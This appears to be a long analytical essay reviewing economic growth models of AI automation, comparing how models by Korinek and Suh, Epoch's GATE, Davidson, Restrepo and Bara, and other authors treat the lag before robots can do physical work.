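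Humanoid robots, which could do a wider range of jobs, are getting cheaper much faster. Robotics and Automation News reports that the average price of humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, halving about every 14 months. These figures cover only one company, and some models elsewhere cost $250,000 or more. A low price also matters little until the robots can do a useful day's work.

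The number of robots is growing steadily, but from a small base. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) put the world's stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, about one for every 66 manufacturing employees and up 9 percent in a year. At that rate the stock doubles every eight years. Several readers and interviewers have objected that abundant AI would speed up robotics. Marinescu replies that robots need maintenance, are made of materials that cost money, and mostly suit a single application.

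She also suggests that "physical" could mean whatever machines can't yet do, in which case the model would still apply as robots improve. Better robots would raise the ceiling on output but not remove it. If the part of the economy that still needs people shrank to 20 percent of income, the ceiling at σ = 0.6 would be 11 times current output, even if nobody changed jobs.

### Evidence that intelligence saturates

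Some of the paper's evidence concerns clever individuals. Among the top 3 percent of earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as earnings rise. Lewis Terman's study of children with IQs above 140 found that they did reasonably well, though not all did spectacularly, and two children he tested and rejected later won Nobel Prizes. These findings are about who gets ahead within an economy, where luck, health and family also matter. They don't show how total output would change if a country had a hundred times as many competent accountants and engineers. In the model, Kᵢ represents this quantity of work.

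Research is a closer comparison because it involves adding more minds. Economists have found that research productivity, the growth that each researcher contributes, keeps falling as the number of researchers rises. Kording and Marinescu put the decline at 8 to 10 percent a year. The original study's summary, as quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, is that US research productivity halves every 13 years, or falls about 5 percent a year.

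At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. AI capital that doubles every six months doubles 26 times in 13 years. If AI could do research without people, growth could therefore be much faster even as research productivity fell. Physical bottlenecks within research are a better argument for saturation. Kording and Marinescu give the example of new medicines, which need trials on human patients however many hypotheses software produces.

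The computer era is the best test in the paper because the cost of a cognitive input, computing, halved about every two years. Yet information technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. Two bottlenecks could explain why it didn't add more. Computers couldn't do physical work such as building houses, and they also couldn't do most cognitive work, such as managing a project, writing a legal argument or designing a drug.

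The baseline model includes only one of these bottlenecks. It treats intelligence tasks as good substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 2.2, so a huge amount of computing on a few tasks can make up for a lack of automation in the rest. At α = 0.14, a thousandfold increase in AI capital would bring output to more than 90 percent of the ceiling even if AI took over no new tasks. Computing power has grown far more than a thousandfold since the 1970s, but output has not followed this pattern. Kording and Marinescu also test an elasticity of 0.9 between intelligence tasks, which fits the history better. With that value, the human share of cognitive work could have held growth back throughout the computer era, and full cognitive automation would remove that limit.

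Early studies of generative AI are weak evidence for the same reason. The assistants they examined helped people with parts of their jobs, and the people remained the bottleneck. Kording and Marinescu cite a Danish study in which chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their time, and a 2024 US survey in which savings averaged 1.4 percent across all workers.

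## Simulations in which tasks are automated in order of difficulty

In Kording and Marinescu's model, machines never take over physical tasks. Another group of models has no separate physical sector. These models rank all tasks, from arithmetic to plumbing, on one scale of difficulty, and AI automates the easiest first. If physical tasks are the hardest for machines, the robotics lag is the time between the automation of the last cognitive task and the last physical one.

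Three models of this kind have produced some of the highest growth projections, from 18 percent to more than 80 percent a year. Those figures are for economies in which AI eventually does every task. If automation stops after the cognitive tasks, the same models still produce several years of fast growth before growth slows.

### Korinek and Suh's moving frontier

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or noticing that a student looks confused, and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Adding up a spreadsheet is near the bottom, and walking over uneven ground is much higher.

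A frontier moves up this ranking at a constant exponential rate, as computing power has done for decades. Below the frontier, machines and people can both do a task, and one unit of capital replaces one unit of labor. Above it, only people can. Let Φ be the share of tasks below the frontier, K capital and L labor. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so output is

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

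where A is a constant level of productivity. As Φ rises, the economy spreads its capital over more tasks and concentrates its workers on fewer. Once Φ passes K/(K + L), there are more than enough workers for the tasks that only people can do. Some of them then work alongside machines, and output is simply A(K + L). With the paper's starting values (K = 4.6, L = 1, Φ = 0.61), that happens when machines can do 82 percent of tasks, or later if capital has grown in the meantime.

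Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. Two end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can. They take the dates for AGI from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who thought it might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Path of automation | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | About 2% a year |
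| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | Rises to 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | Rises to 18% a year, sooner |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks within a few years, then progress slowly through a long tail | Fast for several years, then slow |

The simulation with a bout of automation comes closest to automating only cognitive work, and the paper gives the rapid automation of cognitive jobs as an example of what could cause such a bout. Labor stops being scarce in the first few years. Until it becomes scarce again, the model's equations imply that consumption grows 18 percent a year. Around year 9, the economy has built enough capital to make labor scarce again. From then on, growth depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. If they take over 1 percent of what remains each year, growth falls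 back toward 2 percent.

### Where the 18 percent comes from

After full automation, labor soon becomes negligible beside the growing stock of capital, so output is roughly A times K. At A = 0.5, a machine that costs $100 produces $50 of output a year. Wear and tear, δ, takes $10 of that, which leaves a return of 40 percent. Households would want a return of 4 percent just to keep their consumption level over time. (The paper writes this discount rate as ρ, which is unrelated to the ρ in the CES function.) A higher return persuades them to consume less now and more later, and η measures how much they dislike the unevenness. Growth is therefore

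(A − ρ − δ)/η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2 = 0.18

The result is very sensitive to A, the productivity of capital that works without people. Korinek and Suh describe their value of A as standard, but nobody has observed an economy that runs on such capital. In the Anthropic Institute's model, the US capital stock is worth 3.5 years of GDP. If a fully automated economy needed as much capital relative to its GDP, A would be 0.29 and growth would be 7 percent. If machines could produce output worth their own cost in a year, A would be 1 and growth would be 43 percent.

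Growth of 18 percent also requires households to invest 56 percent of output. The world saves about 27 percent, according to *GATE*. At that rate the fully automated economy would grow only 3.5 percent a year (0.27 × 0.5 − 0.1). People would probably save more if investments returned 40 percent a year, but the model assumes that they double their saving and that builders can turn all of it into working machines without delay.

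Automation also has to continue indefinitely, though it need not reach 100 percent by any particular date. If machines took over 9 percent of the remaining tasks every year, growth would approach the same 18 percent. But if automation stopped while some tasks still required people, growth would eventually end, because the basic model has no other source of progress.

### Stopping after the cognitive tasks

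Korinek and Suh say in a footnote that an extension will treat cognitive and physical tasks separately, but none of the paper's five extensions does so. They seem to expect robotics to lag only briefly, since they write that progress in robotics will probably expose non-routine manual jobs to AI in much the same way as cognitive ones.

Korinek and Suh's equations can still show what happens if AI takes over the cognitive share of human tasks and automation then stops. The table uses the two estimates of that share from earlier sections, 34 and 62 percent. Korinek and Suh prove that output must lie between two bounds. The lower bound is output with capital at its starting level, and the upper bound is output after capital has grown until further investment is no longer profitable.

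| Human tasks that AI takes over | Output with the starting capital | Output after capital has adjusted | Capital needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34% | 1.26 times | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |
| 62% | 1.31 times | 5.8 times | 8.7 times |
| 100% | 1.31 times | no limit | no limit |

With the starting capital, full automation raises output no more than automating 62 percent of human tasks does, because there aren't enough machines to use the extra ability. Almost all the gain comes from building more capital. If the economy reached the upper bound in 20 years, growth would average 3.8 percent a year in the first row and 9.2 percent in the second. Growth would then stop until robots could start doing the physical tasks.

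These calculations let capital move freely between tasks, as if a warehouse could become a data center. One of the paper's extensions drops that assumption. When a large group of tasks suddenly becomes automatable, the economy starts with none of the machines it needs for them, so people keep doing the work. All new investment goes into those machines until they are no more profitable than other capital. Korinek and Suh had computer chips in mind, but robots would cause the same delay, because even after software could control a robot plumber, someone would have to build millions of them.

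Another extension lets AI automate research. Output then becomes infinite at a finite date if

Γ / [(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] > 1

where Γ is the share of research tasks that machines can do. The parameter θ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. If they do neither, θ is 0, and the condition is that machines do a larger share of research than people do of production. Cognitive-only automation could plausibly meet it. If ideas get harder to find, θ is negative and the economy needs more automation. But Korinek and Suh set σ to 1 for this proof, which removes the ceiling that physical work would otherwise put on output, so the result says little about an economy where physical work is a bottleneck.

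The paper also considers resources in fixed supply, such as land and minerals. If production needs them, growth eventually ends even with full automation.

### GATE and the cost of moving the frontier

In Korinek and Suh's model, the automation frontier advances by itself, but in Epoch AI's *GATE* every advance requires investment. *GATE* models the world economy as run by a single planner who tries to maximize people's consumption over their lifetimes. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, research on chips and research on algorithms.

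Chips and research together determine effective compute. The planner uses part of it to train larger AI systems, which can do more kinds of tasks, and the rest to run "digital workers" on the tasks AI can already do. Digital workers raise output, and higher output pays for more chips and research.

The simulations use a simple curve to link training compute to the share of tasks AI can do. By default, AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start, and the largest training run in early 2025 used 5 × 10^25 operations. The share starts to rise once training runs reach about 4 × 10^30 operations. Each further tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do every task at about 3 × 10^36 operations. Harder tasks also take more compute to run, and a digital worker on the hardest task needs a billion times as much as one on the easiest.

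In *GATE*, the default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. Research in the model improves only chips and algorithms, so AI makes no discoveries that would, for example, help a builder work faster. *GATE* says this omission could make its growth estimates too low.

### Physical tasks in GATE

The model doesn't distinguish physical from cognitive tasks. The paper lists this as a limitation and says the distinction is likely to be especially important, since AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world. Epoch AI left the distinction out partly because there are no good measurements of the relative economic value of physical tasks or of what it takes to produce robot labor.

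Several settings could stand in for a robotics lag, though none fits well.

| Setting | Default | Effect of a more cautious value | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing needed to train AI for every task | 10^36.5 operations | Full automation comes later | Delays cognitive tasks too |
| Gap in training needs between easy and hard tasks | About a millionfold | Automation takes longer from start to finish | Automation also starts earlier |
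| Extra computing to run AI on the hardest tasks | A billion times | Hard tasks stay expensive for longer | The cost falls as quickly as computing gets cheaper |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.6 | Human tasks limit output more | Applies equally to two cognitive tasks |
| Movement of workers | Free | Displaced office workers can't take physical jobs | All or nothing |

If physical tasks are the hardest, the default curve implies a short lag between AI automating the last cognitive task and the last physical one. Going from 34 percent of tasks to all of them takes 4.4 tenfold increases in effective compute, and going from 62 percent takes 2.5. Training runs have doubled in size about every six months, and better algorithms have halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. Together, these trends increase effective compute elevenfold a year. At this pace, the lag would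 be two to four years.

The planner also never has to build robots. A digital worker needs only computing, whether it does a plumber's job or an accountant's. The model includes adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand chips or ordinary capital quickly, but it doesn't tie the number of digital plumbers to the number of robots.

### Growth on the way to full automation

Potlogea and Ho report that in the default simulation, world growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Explosive growth, above 30 percent a year, requires AI to be able to do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

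They then switched on three optional features that slow growth in the model. With these features on, AI developers capture only part of the value of their research and so do less of it, investors think there is a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers never find other work. Growth still reaches 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

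In these simulations, the economy is always on its way to full automation. Simulated investors may fear that automation will stall, but it never does, and the planner invests heavily in advance because the eventual payoff is so large. The results therefore don't show how fast an economy would grow if AI did 30 or 40 percent of tasks and then stopped.

The production function gives an idea of how much growth there would be if automation did stop. Suppose that digital workers become unlimited in the tasks AI can do and that ordinary capital grows in line with output. The total gain at the default elasticity is then:

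| Share of tasks AI can do | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move to other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 34% | 1.9 times | 2.9 times |
| 62% | 4.4 times | 11.7 times |

An economy that could grow only 2.5-fold would reach that limit in five years at 20 percent growth a year. So GATE's fast growth at 30 percent automation could occur during a robotics lag, but it couldn't continue through a long one. With a cognitive share of 62 percent and free movement of workers, the fast growth could last about 13 years.

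### Doubts about GATE's speed

Under the model's default settings, the world economy grows 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They instead draw qualitative lessons from the model, mainly that bottlenecks slow growth less than they had expected.

Part of the problem is that the planner invests far more in AI than real investors do. It would have spent $25 trillion in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. Federal Reserve staff project that US data center investment will reach an annual rate of $880 billion by the end of 2027, which is less than 4 percent of the planner's spending. Adding investor uncertainty and the weaker incentive to do research to the model lowers the planner's figure only to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why real investors are more cautious, including uncertainty about the cost of automating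 physical tasks, but they can't say which matters most. They conclude that the world may be investing too little, but it is at least as likely that investors know about obstacles the model leaves out.

In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of such growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Their reasons mostly concern physical work. Fradkin points to housing and clinical trials, which are hard to speed up in two years. Benzell notes that output has to rise by that much on average across all sectors, including the work of people who mine ore by hand in Africa and of millions of cleaners in India.

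Benzell also objects that the model uses one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, so trimming a hedge can replace driving a bus exactly as well as washing hair can replace cutting it. This matters when AI automates only cognitive work, because two kinds of office work may replace each other easily while neither can replace roofing. A single average of 0.6 would then understate how tightly physical work limits output after AI has automated office work.

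Fradkin doubts that automating a task always saves labor. Software now writes the podcast's transcript, for example, but without it the podcast would probably have no transcript. Both economists also object that the paper simply assumes the curve relating computing to automation. The paper describes its evidence for the curve's steepness as weak, and the growth rates depend directly on that steepness.

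### Davidson's model

GATE's curve is adapted from an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Davidson combined Ajeya Cotra's method for forecasting AI from computing power with economists' growth models of automation. In the abstract of his 2023 report, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an assessment of the report, calls this gap the model's most important parameter.

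The model's best-known result is that AI would cross the gap in about three years. The companion post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* defines the endpoint as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks, so the three years are an estimate for cognitive work and don't include the wait for robots that can do physical work. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the gap more broadly, as going from 20 to 100 percent of all human jobs.

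### Decades of fast growth from partial automation

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* uses a modified version of Davidson's model to argue that explosive growth doesn't require AI to do everything. People may keep some tasks permanently. Lawyers' associations threatened the startup DoNotPay with prosecution when it planned to use AI to give live advice during a court case, and expensive buildings still employ doormen although automatic doors are common. Long-run growth then depends on the task that improves most slowly, but automating the other tasks can raise output very quickly before that limit takes hold. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) also count rapid automation over a short period among the three main ways AI could cause explosive growth.

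The modification puts a permanent cap on the share of tasks AI can ever do and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

| Cap on automation | How long double-digit growth lasts | Peak growth of world output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Indefinitely, from 2037 | 85% |
| 95% | 47 years, from 2037 | 71% |
| 90% | 34 years, from 2038 | 60% |
| 80% | 14 years, from 2038 | 44% |
| 60% | 10 years, from 2038 | 23% |
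| 40% | 5 years, from 2044 | 12% |
| 20% | Growth never reaches double digits | 6% |

Double-digit growth lasts for decades only if AI can do about 90 percent of tasks, far more than any estimate of the cognitive share. If AI can do 62 percent of tasks, the table implies that growth would peak a little above 23 percent and stay in double digits for about ten years. At 34 percent, growth would peak at around 10 percent and might not reach double digits. The model therefore supports the claim that automating only cognitive work would cause a temporary boom, but not that the boom would last for decades.

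The results are more optimistic if the model replaces the permanent cap on automation with a long tail of tasks that need much more training compute than the rest. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* gives robotics as a possible example.

| Tasks in the tail | Extra training compute needed | Peak growth | Years from the start of double-digit growth to full automation |
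| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 109% | 5 |
| 30% | 1,000 times | 56% | 8 |
| 30% | 1 million times | 35% | 12 |
| 30% | 1 billion times | 35% | 24 |
| 50% | 1,000 times | 75% | 9 |
| 50% | 1 million times | 45% | 16 |
| 50% | 1 billion times | 37% | 41 |

In every row, growth stays in double digits from the late 2030s on, even when half of all tasks are in the tail and AI takes 41 years to finish them. But if automation is permanently capped at 60 percent, double-digit growth ends after ten years.

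This is probably because AI keeps automating tasks in the tail as computing grows. Each automated task leaves fewer for people, who can then put more work into those that remain. In this model, whether robots gradually take over physical tasks during the robotics lag therefore matters more than how long the lag lasts. Growth can stay high for decades if robots take over warehouse work, then cleaning, then construction, but if they can do almost nothing until the lag ends, the economy behaves until then as it does under the cap.

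### What the long-tail result needs

The simulations apply to physical work only if training compute is the main obstacle to automating it. That assumption is reasonable for much cognitive work, where larger training runs have reliably produced better models. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* acknowledges that robotics has not yet shown as strong a relationship between compute and performance. Training data may be a bigger obstacle. *GATE* notes that data can be especially costly for tasks that involve a body or physical experiments, since someone has to collect it in the real world.

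Firms also have to put new abilities to use soon after AI acquires them. This is less plausible for robots, according to a reader's comment on the post. A company can replace the model behind its legal software with an update, but a better robot for building cars might take decades to reach every factory. The reader adds that robots work at limited speed. A tail measured only in training compute leaves out these delays. They would make double-digit growth harder to sustain through a long robotics lag, because physical tasks would be automated more slowly than the simulations assume.

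The timing of the first gains is also uncertain. In Davidson's original model, automating even 1 percent of tasks requires several orders of magnitude more computing than the AI of 2023 used. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* objects that AI could already do more than 1 percent of economically relevant tasks, but firms had not deployed it. Its long-tail simulations therefore start the automation curve at the AI of the time. If slow deployment held automation back, it should also delay the use of later, more capable systems, and the whole boom would come later and be more gradual.

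## How long the robotics lag lasts: a model with an eighty-year gap and the case for a short one

Most of the models so far assume a robotics lag or leave it out, and few explain why it would last five years instead of fifty. Of the two lines of work that do, one treats the lag as a shortage of computing power, and its main example gives a lag of about 80 years. According to the other, AI able to do all cognitive work would quickly help people build the robots it lacks, so the lag might last only a few years.

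### Growth that follows computing power

The long estimate extends a model by an economist at Yale. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can eventually do any kind of work, given enough computing power. The amount of a task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labor spent on it, Q is the computing power spent on it, and α is the computing power that replaces one unit of human labor. If α is infinite, only people can do the task.

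Some work is a bottleneck in this model, meaning output can't grow forever unless the economy does more of that work or the work's price rises without limit. Food and energy production are likely examples. Other work, such as hospitality or the arts, is supplementary, and the economy can keep growing without more of it.

Suppose computers did all the accounting and people did all the farming. As computing power grew, the economy would have more and more accounting and the same amount of food. Sooner or later it would pay to move some computing power to farming, however inefficient computers were at it. By this reasoning, computers end up doing every bottleneck task, though people may work alongside them. Output then becomes

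Y = A·(Q + the human workforce measured in computing power)

with A constant, so in the long run output grows exactly as fast as computing power. If computers also do the scientific work, output grows faster than computing power by a factor of 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. At β = 3, for example, growth would be a third faster. Growth stays finite as long as the growth of computing power does.

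Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines a physical task needs. Where necessary, Q stands for a bundle of computing power and energy. Nobody has to build robots in this model, so robotics lags only if physical tasks need much more computing power than cognitive ones.

### A ten-million-fold difference in cost

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, a short paper that Marc Bara of Esade Business School posted in September 2025, adds that difference. It divides tasks into cognitive and physical ones and gives the physical ones a far higher α. Its numerical example has one task of each kind, which together produce output according to a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights:

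Y = (cognitive work)^0.5 × (physical work)^0.5

In the model, replacing an hour of human work takes 10^14 computer operations if the work is cognitive and 10^21 if it is physical. The economy starts with 10^22 operations a year, and this grows 22 percent a year. The workforce supplies a billion hours a year. Computers can therefore replace the whole workforce at cognitive work once they perform 10^23 operations a year, after 11.5 years. They become worth using for physical work at 10^30 operations a year, after 92.1 years.

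Bara gives a growth formula only for the years between those dates. If the number of physical workers and their productivity stay constant, output in those years grows half as fast as computing power, or about 10.5 percent a year. Growth in the other periods follows from the production function if people can change jobs freely and the economy uses computing power where it adds most to output.

For the first 11.5 years, people do both kinds of work, and computers add a growing amount of cognitive work. Growth rises from 1.8 to 10.5 percent a year as the computers' contribution catches up with the workforce's. After year 92, when computers also start doing physical work, growth climbs from 10.5 percent toward 22 percent, the rate in Restrepo's original model.

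An economy that grows 10.5 percent a year for 80 years ends up more than 3,000 times as large. That happens only because the Cobb-Douglas function sets σ to 1, so output has no ceiling. The last column below shows the same example with σ = 0.5.

| Year | Growth at σ = 1 | Growth at σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 11.5 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 10.5% | 3.1% |
| 30 | 10.5% | 0.5% |
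| 50 | 10.5% | under 0.1% |
| 80 | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| 92 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 18% | 18% |
| Long run | 22% | 22% |

At σ = 0.5, the economy stops growing much sooner. After year 11.5, it only doubles in size before it reaches the ceiling on output, and it then stagnates for about half a century. From around year 52, extra cognitive work is worth so little that it makes sense to use a little computing power on physical work, despite the cost. But computers don't add 10 percent to the physical work people do until about year 81. An 80-year lag is thus compatible with either eight decades of double-digit growth or a brief boom followed by a very long pause.

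### The formula for the lag

The lag in this example depends on only two numbers. Computing power has to grow from the amount that can replace the workforce at cognitive work to the amount that can replace it at physical work. The size of the workforce cancels out, which leaves

lag = ln(α for physical work / α for cognitive work) / growth rate of computing power

With a cost ratio of 10^7 and a continuous growth rate of 0.2 (22 percent a year), the lag is ln(10^7)/0.2, or 80.6 years.

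The lag is more robust than the dates because so much cancels out. The example's billion hours of labor are the work of only about 500,000 full-time workers. A workforce closer to the world's, about 7,000 times as large, would put both dates 44 years later. Bara also introduces the 10^22 operations as a rate per second but uses the figure in the example as a rate per year. Correcting that would move both dates 86 years earlier. Neither change affects the 80.6-year gap between the dates.

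The cost ratio is a much weaker point. By Bara's own figures, reasoning with a model like GPT-4 takes 10^11 to 10^13 operations per second, and dexterous robot control takes 10^15 to 10^18. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 100 to 10 million, and the example uses the top of that range.

| Cost ratio | Computing power grows 22% a year | Doubles every year | Triples every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
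| 100 | 23 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 46 years | 13 years | 8 years |
| 10 million | 81 years | 23 years | 15 years |

Some physical tasks might have an infinite α, in which case the lag would never end for them. Bara allows for this because of limits such as energy use and the need to react in real time.

### How fast computing power has grown

The assumed growth of 22 percent a year is far below the recent rate. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson, January 2026) estimates that the world's total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), capacity tripled in 2025 and was likely to grow about as fast in 2026.

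More recent figures are slightly lower. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But useful capacity can grow faster than raw computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. With a cost ratio of 10 million, the lag is 17 years if growth is 2.6-fold a year and 11 years if it is 4.6-fold.

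Such growth probably can't last that long. AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a dollar would buy about 50 times as much computing power after 15 years, so to get ten million times as much, the world would also have to spend 200,000 times as much money. Epoch AI estimates that the world already spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers, almost 1 percent of world output, and doubts that this spending can keep rising so fast unless AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

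If the cost ratio really is 10 million, more computing power alone won't close the gap in 15 years, and better algorithms would have to close much of it. Each tenfold reduction in the computing power that physical tasks need shortens the lag by 11.5 years if computing power grows 22 percent a year, or by about two years if it triples annually. At recent growth rates, computing power would overcome a ratio of 100 in only four or five years.

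### Whether computing power is what holds robots back

The formula also assumes that engineers already know how to turn computing power into physical skill. It therefore fits only the first of two kinds of transition that Restrepo distinguishes, in which algorithms exist but computing power is too scarce to use them widely. In the second kind, computing power is plentiful but the algorithms don't yet exist, so α stays infinite until someone discovers them, when it suddenly drops.

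Robots seem closer to the second. Epoch AI found that even the largest models for robotic manipulation were typically trained with about 1 percent as much computing power as leading models in other fields. Robotics companies could train models a hundred times as large with today's chips, and presumably would if that were enough to produce a robot plumber.

Data may be the scarcer input. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that robots can't yet behave reliably in general environments because their training data are neither large nor varied enough, while language models had an enormous dataset. More computation can't replace a record of how a rusted pipe feels when it starts to turn, unless a simulation captures the same thing.

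Moravec's paradox doesn't show that the gap is permanent either. Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was difficult or impossible to give computers the perception and mobility of a one-year-old (quoted in AI as Normal Technology, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*). Computers have since caught up on part of that. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that machines could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining objects in photographs until the 2010s. Perception lagged arithmetic by about 60 years, then improved quickly once researchers had suitable methods and data. This precedent suggests a long lag if robotics is at an early stage and a short one if it is close to having such methods and data.

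### How AI could shorten the wait

The argument for a short lag is that automating cognitive work would speed up robotics. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call the result an industrial explosion, a rapid and sustained acceleration of industrial growth. People would still have to build and test the first capable general-purpose robots, but AI systems could design the robots and manage the people building them.

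In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the process into three phases. AI first directs human labor, then machines copy themselves without human help, and finally industry assembles products atom by atom. Only the first phase falls within the robotics lag. A novice guided by an expert AI through an earpiece might repair a boiler or wire a factory without first training for years. This would increase the supply of physical work and so raise the ceiling on output, even without robots.

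AI could also do most of the research behind better robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI would compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. To account for physical experiments, they give cognitive work a 70 percent weight in research and physical inputs 30 percent. Under these weights, making progress ten times as fast takes about 3.7 times as much AI effort as it would if research needed only cognitive work. That is a small obstacle if AI research effort grows by many orders of magnitude.

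That calculation uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes that clever enough researchers can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. At σ = 0.5, with the same weights and a fixed amount of equipment, even unlimited AI effort would make progress only about 2.5 times faster. If robotics needed another 30 years at today's pace, research ten times faster would cut the wait to three years, but a 2.5-times speedup would cut it only to 12. So σ, the elasticity that determines growth during the lag, also affects how long the lag lasts.

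Binder goes further and argues that AI able to do every remote job could already operate a robot. Some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. People have used remote-controlled machines for decades to handle radioactive material, build underwater structures and perform surgery, so the hardware can evidently do skilled work with a competent operator.

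Taken literally, the definition of cognitive work supports this argument, because it includes steering a machine remotely. AI that could do all cognitive work could therefore steer robots, and the lag would last only as long as it took to build them. But very few people steer machines remotely today, and those who do draw on a lifetime of experience with physical objects. AI could take over nearly all the remote work in the economy without learning to steer machines, and most of the growth models would then count cognitive work as automated.

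Progress in language models has not automatically helped robots so far. According to the Substack newsletter ameliakmichael, robotics companies mostly scale up their own models on their own data. They use small vision-language models to interpret commands and identify objects, and those models are already good enough, so a new frontier model rarely leads directly to a better robot. This could change if AI did robotics research itself.

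### The reward for building robots

As the shortage of physical labor drives up its price, machines that can do the same work become more valuable. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of labor that costs $30 an hour. That assumes the robot works as fast as a person. A robot working at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day would take six to seven months, which most firms would still consider an excellent investment.

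MacAskill and Moorhouse start from a robot priced at $100,000 and a worker who earns $50,000 a year. If the robot works five times as many hours as the worker, it would save the employer $250,000 a year and cost perhaps $25,000 a year to run, so it too would pay for itself in less than six months. If it worked at a quarter of human speed, the payback period would be 2.7 years. Speed therefore matters much more for expensive robots than for cheap ones.

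Robot prices would probably also fall as production grew. Solar panels have become about 20 percent cheaper with each doubling of total installations. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same rate to humanoids and find that increasing cumulative production 100,000-fold would reduce the price by 97.5 percent. Kording and Marinescu think robot prices fall slowly, but they relied on industrial robots, which have a mature market. In 2026, Binder put the price of Unitree's child-sized G1 humanoid at around $13,500 and Tesla's reported target for its full-size Optimus at $20,000.

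### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

Once robots can make more robots, the number of human workers no longer limits production. Estimates of how fast production would then grow differ in what they count.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Equivalent yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binder, all output reinvested | About 1 year | About 100% |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | 20 months | 52% |
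| MacAskill and Moorhouse, factories that build factories | 2.5 years | 32% |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, robots that pay for more robots | About 6 months | About 300% |

Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and the equipment each industry held. He added robots and chips as products and calculated the fastest rate at which the industries could expand together. Robots and chips make up so little of total output that even a tenfold increase in their cost barely changes the result. Even with construction delays, the doubling time is well under two years. The calculation includes no new technology, but it assumes that machines can do every job in the industries that make machines.

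The 2.5-year figure comes from a simpler example, in which a factory takes two years to build another and three quarters of all factories work on expansion. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling times, for which the main evidence comes from biology. Fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week in ideal conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse use them to show what self-copying systems can achieve, but don't predict that industry would match them.

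All of these figures measure physical output, not GDP. Measured GDP could grow much more slowly than the number of factories because goods would become so cheap. The figures also describe the economy after the lag has ended. Binder's simulation of the transition is more relevant to the lag itself. In it, if AI capable of all cognitive work arrived today, total production would take several years to double, because the economy has few autonomous robots and few spare machine tools to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

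If "several years" means five, physical output would grow about 15 percent a year during the build-out. Binder expects many people to move into factory work in those years, and prices of physical goods to rise at first as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Part of the growth would therefore come from diverting resources away from consumption.

### What robots could do in 2026

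Robots were still far from doing most physical work in early 2026. *Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 assessment by Rivière and Denain for Epoch AI, examined how reliably and how fast robots performed specific tasks without human control. Robots that mainly navigate were already delivering food and moving goods around warehouses. Robots that handle objects worked commercially only on simple tasks in controlled surroundings.

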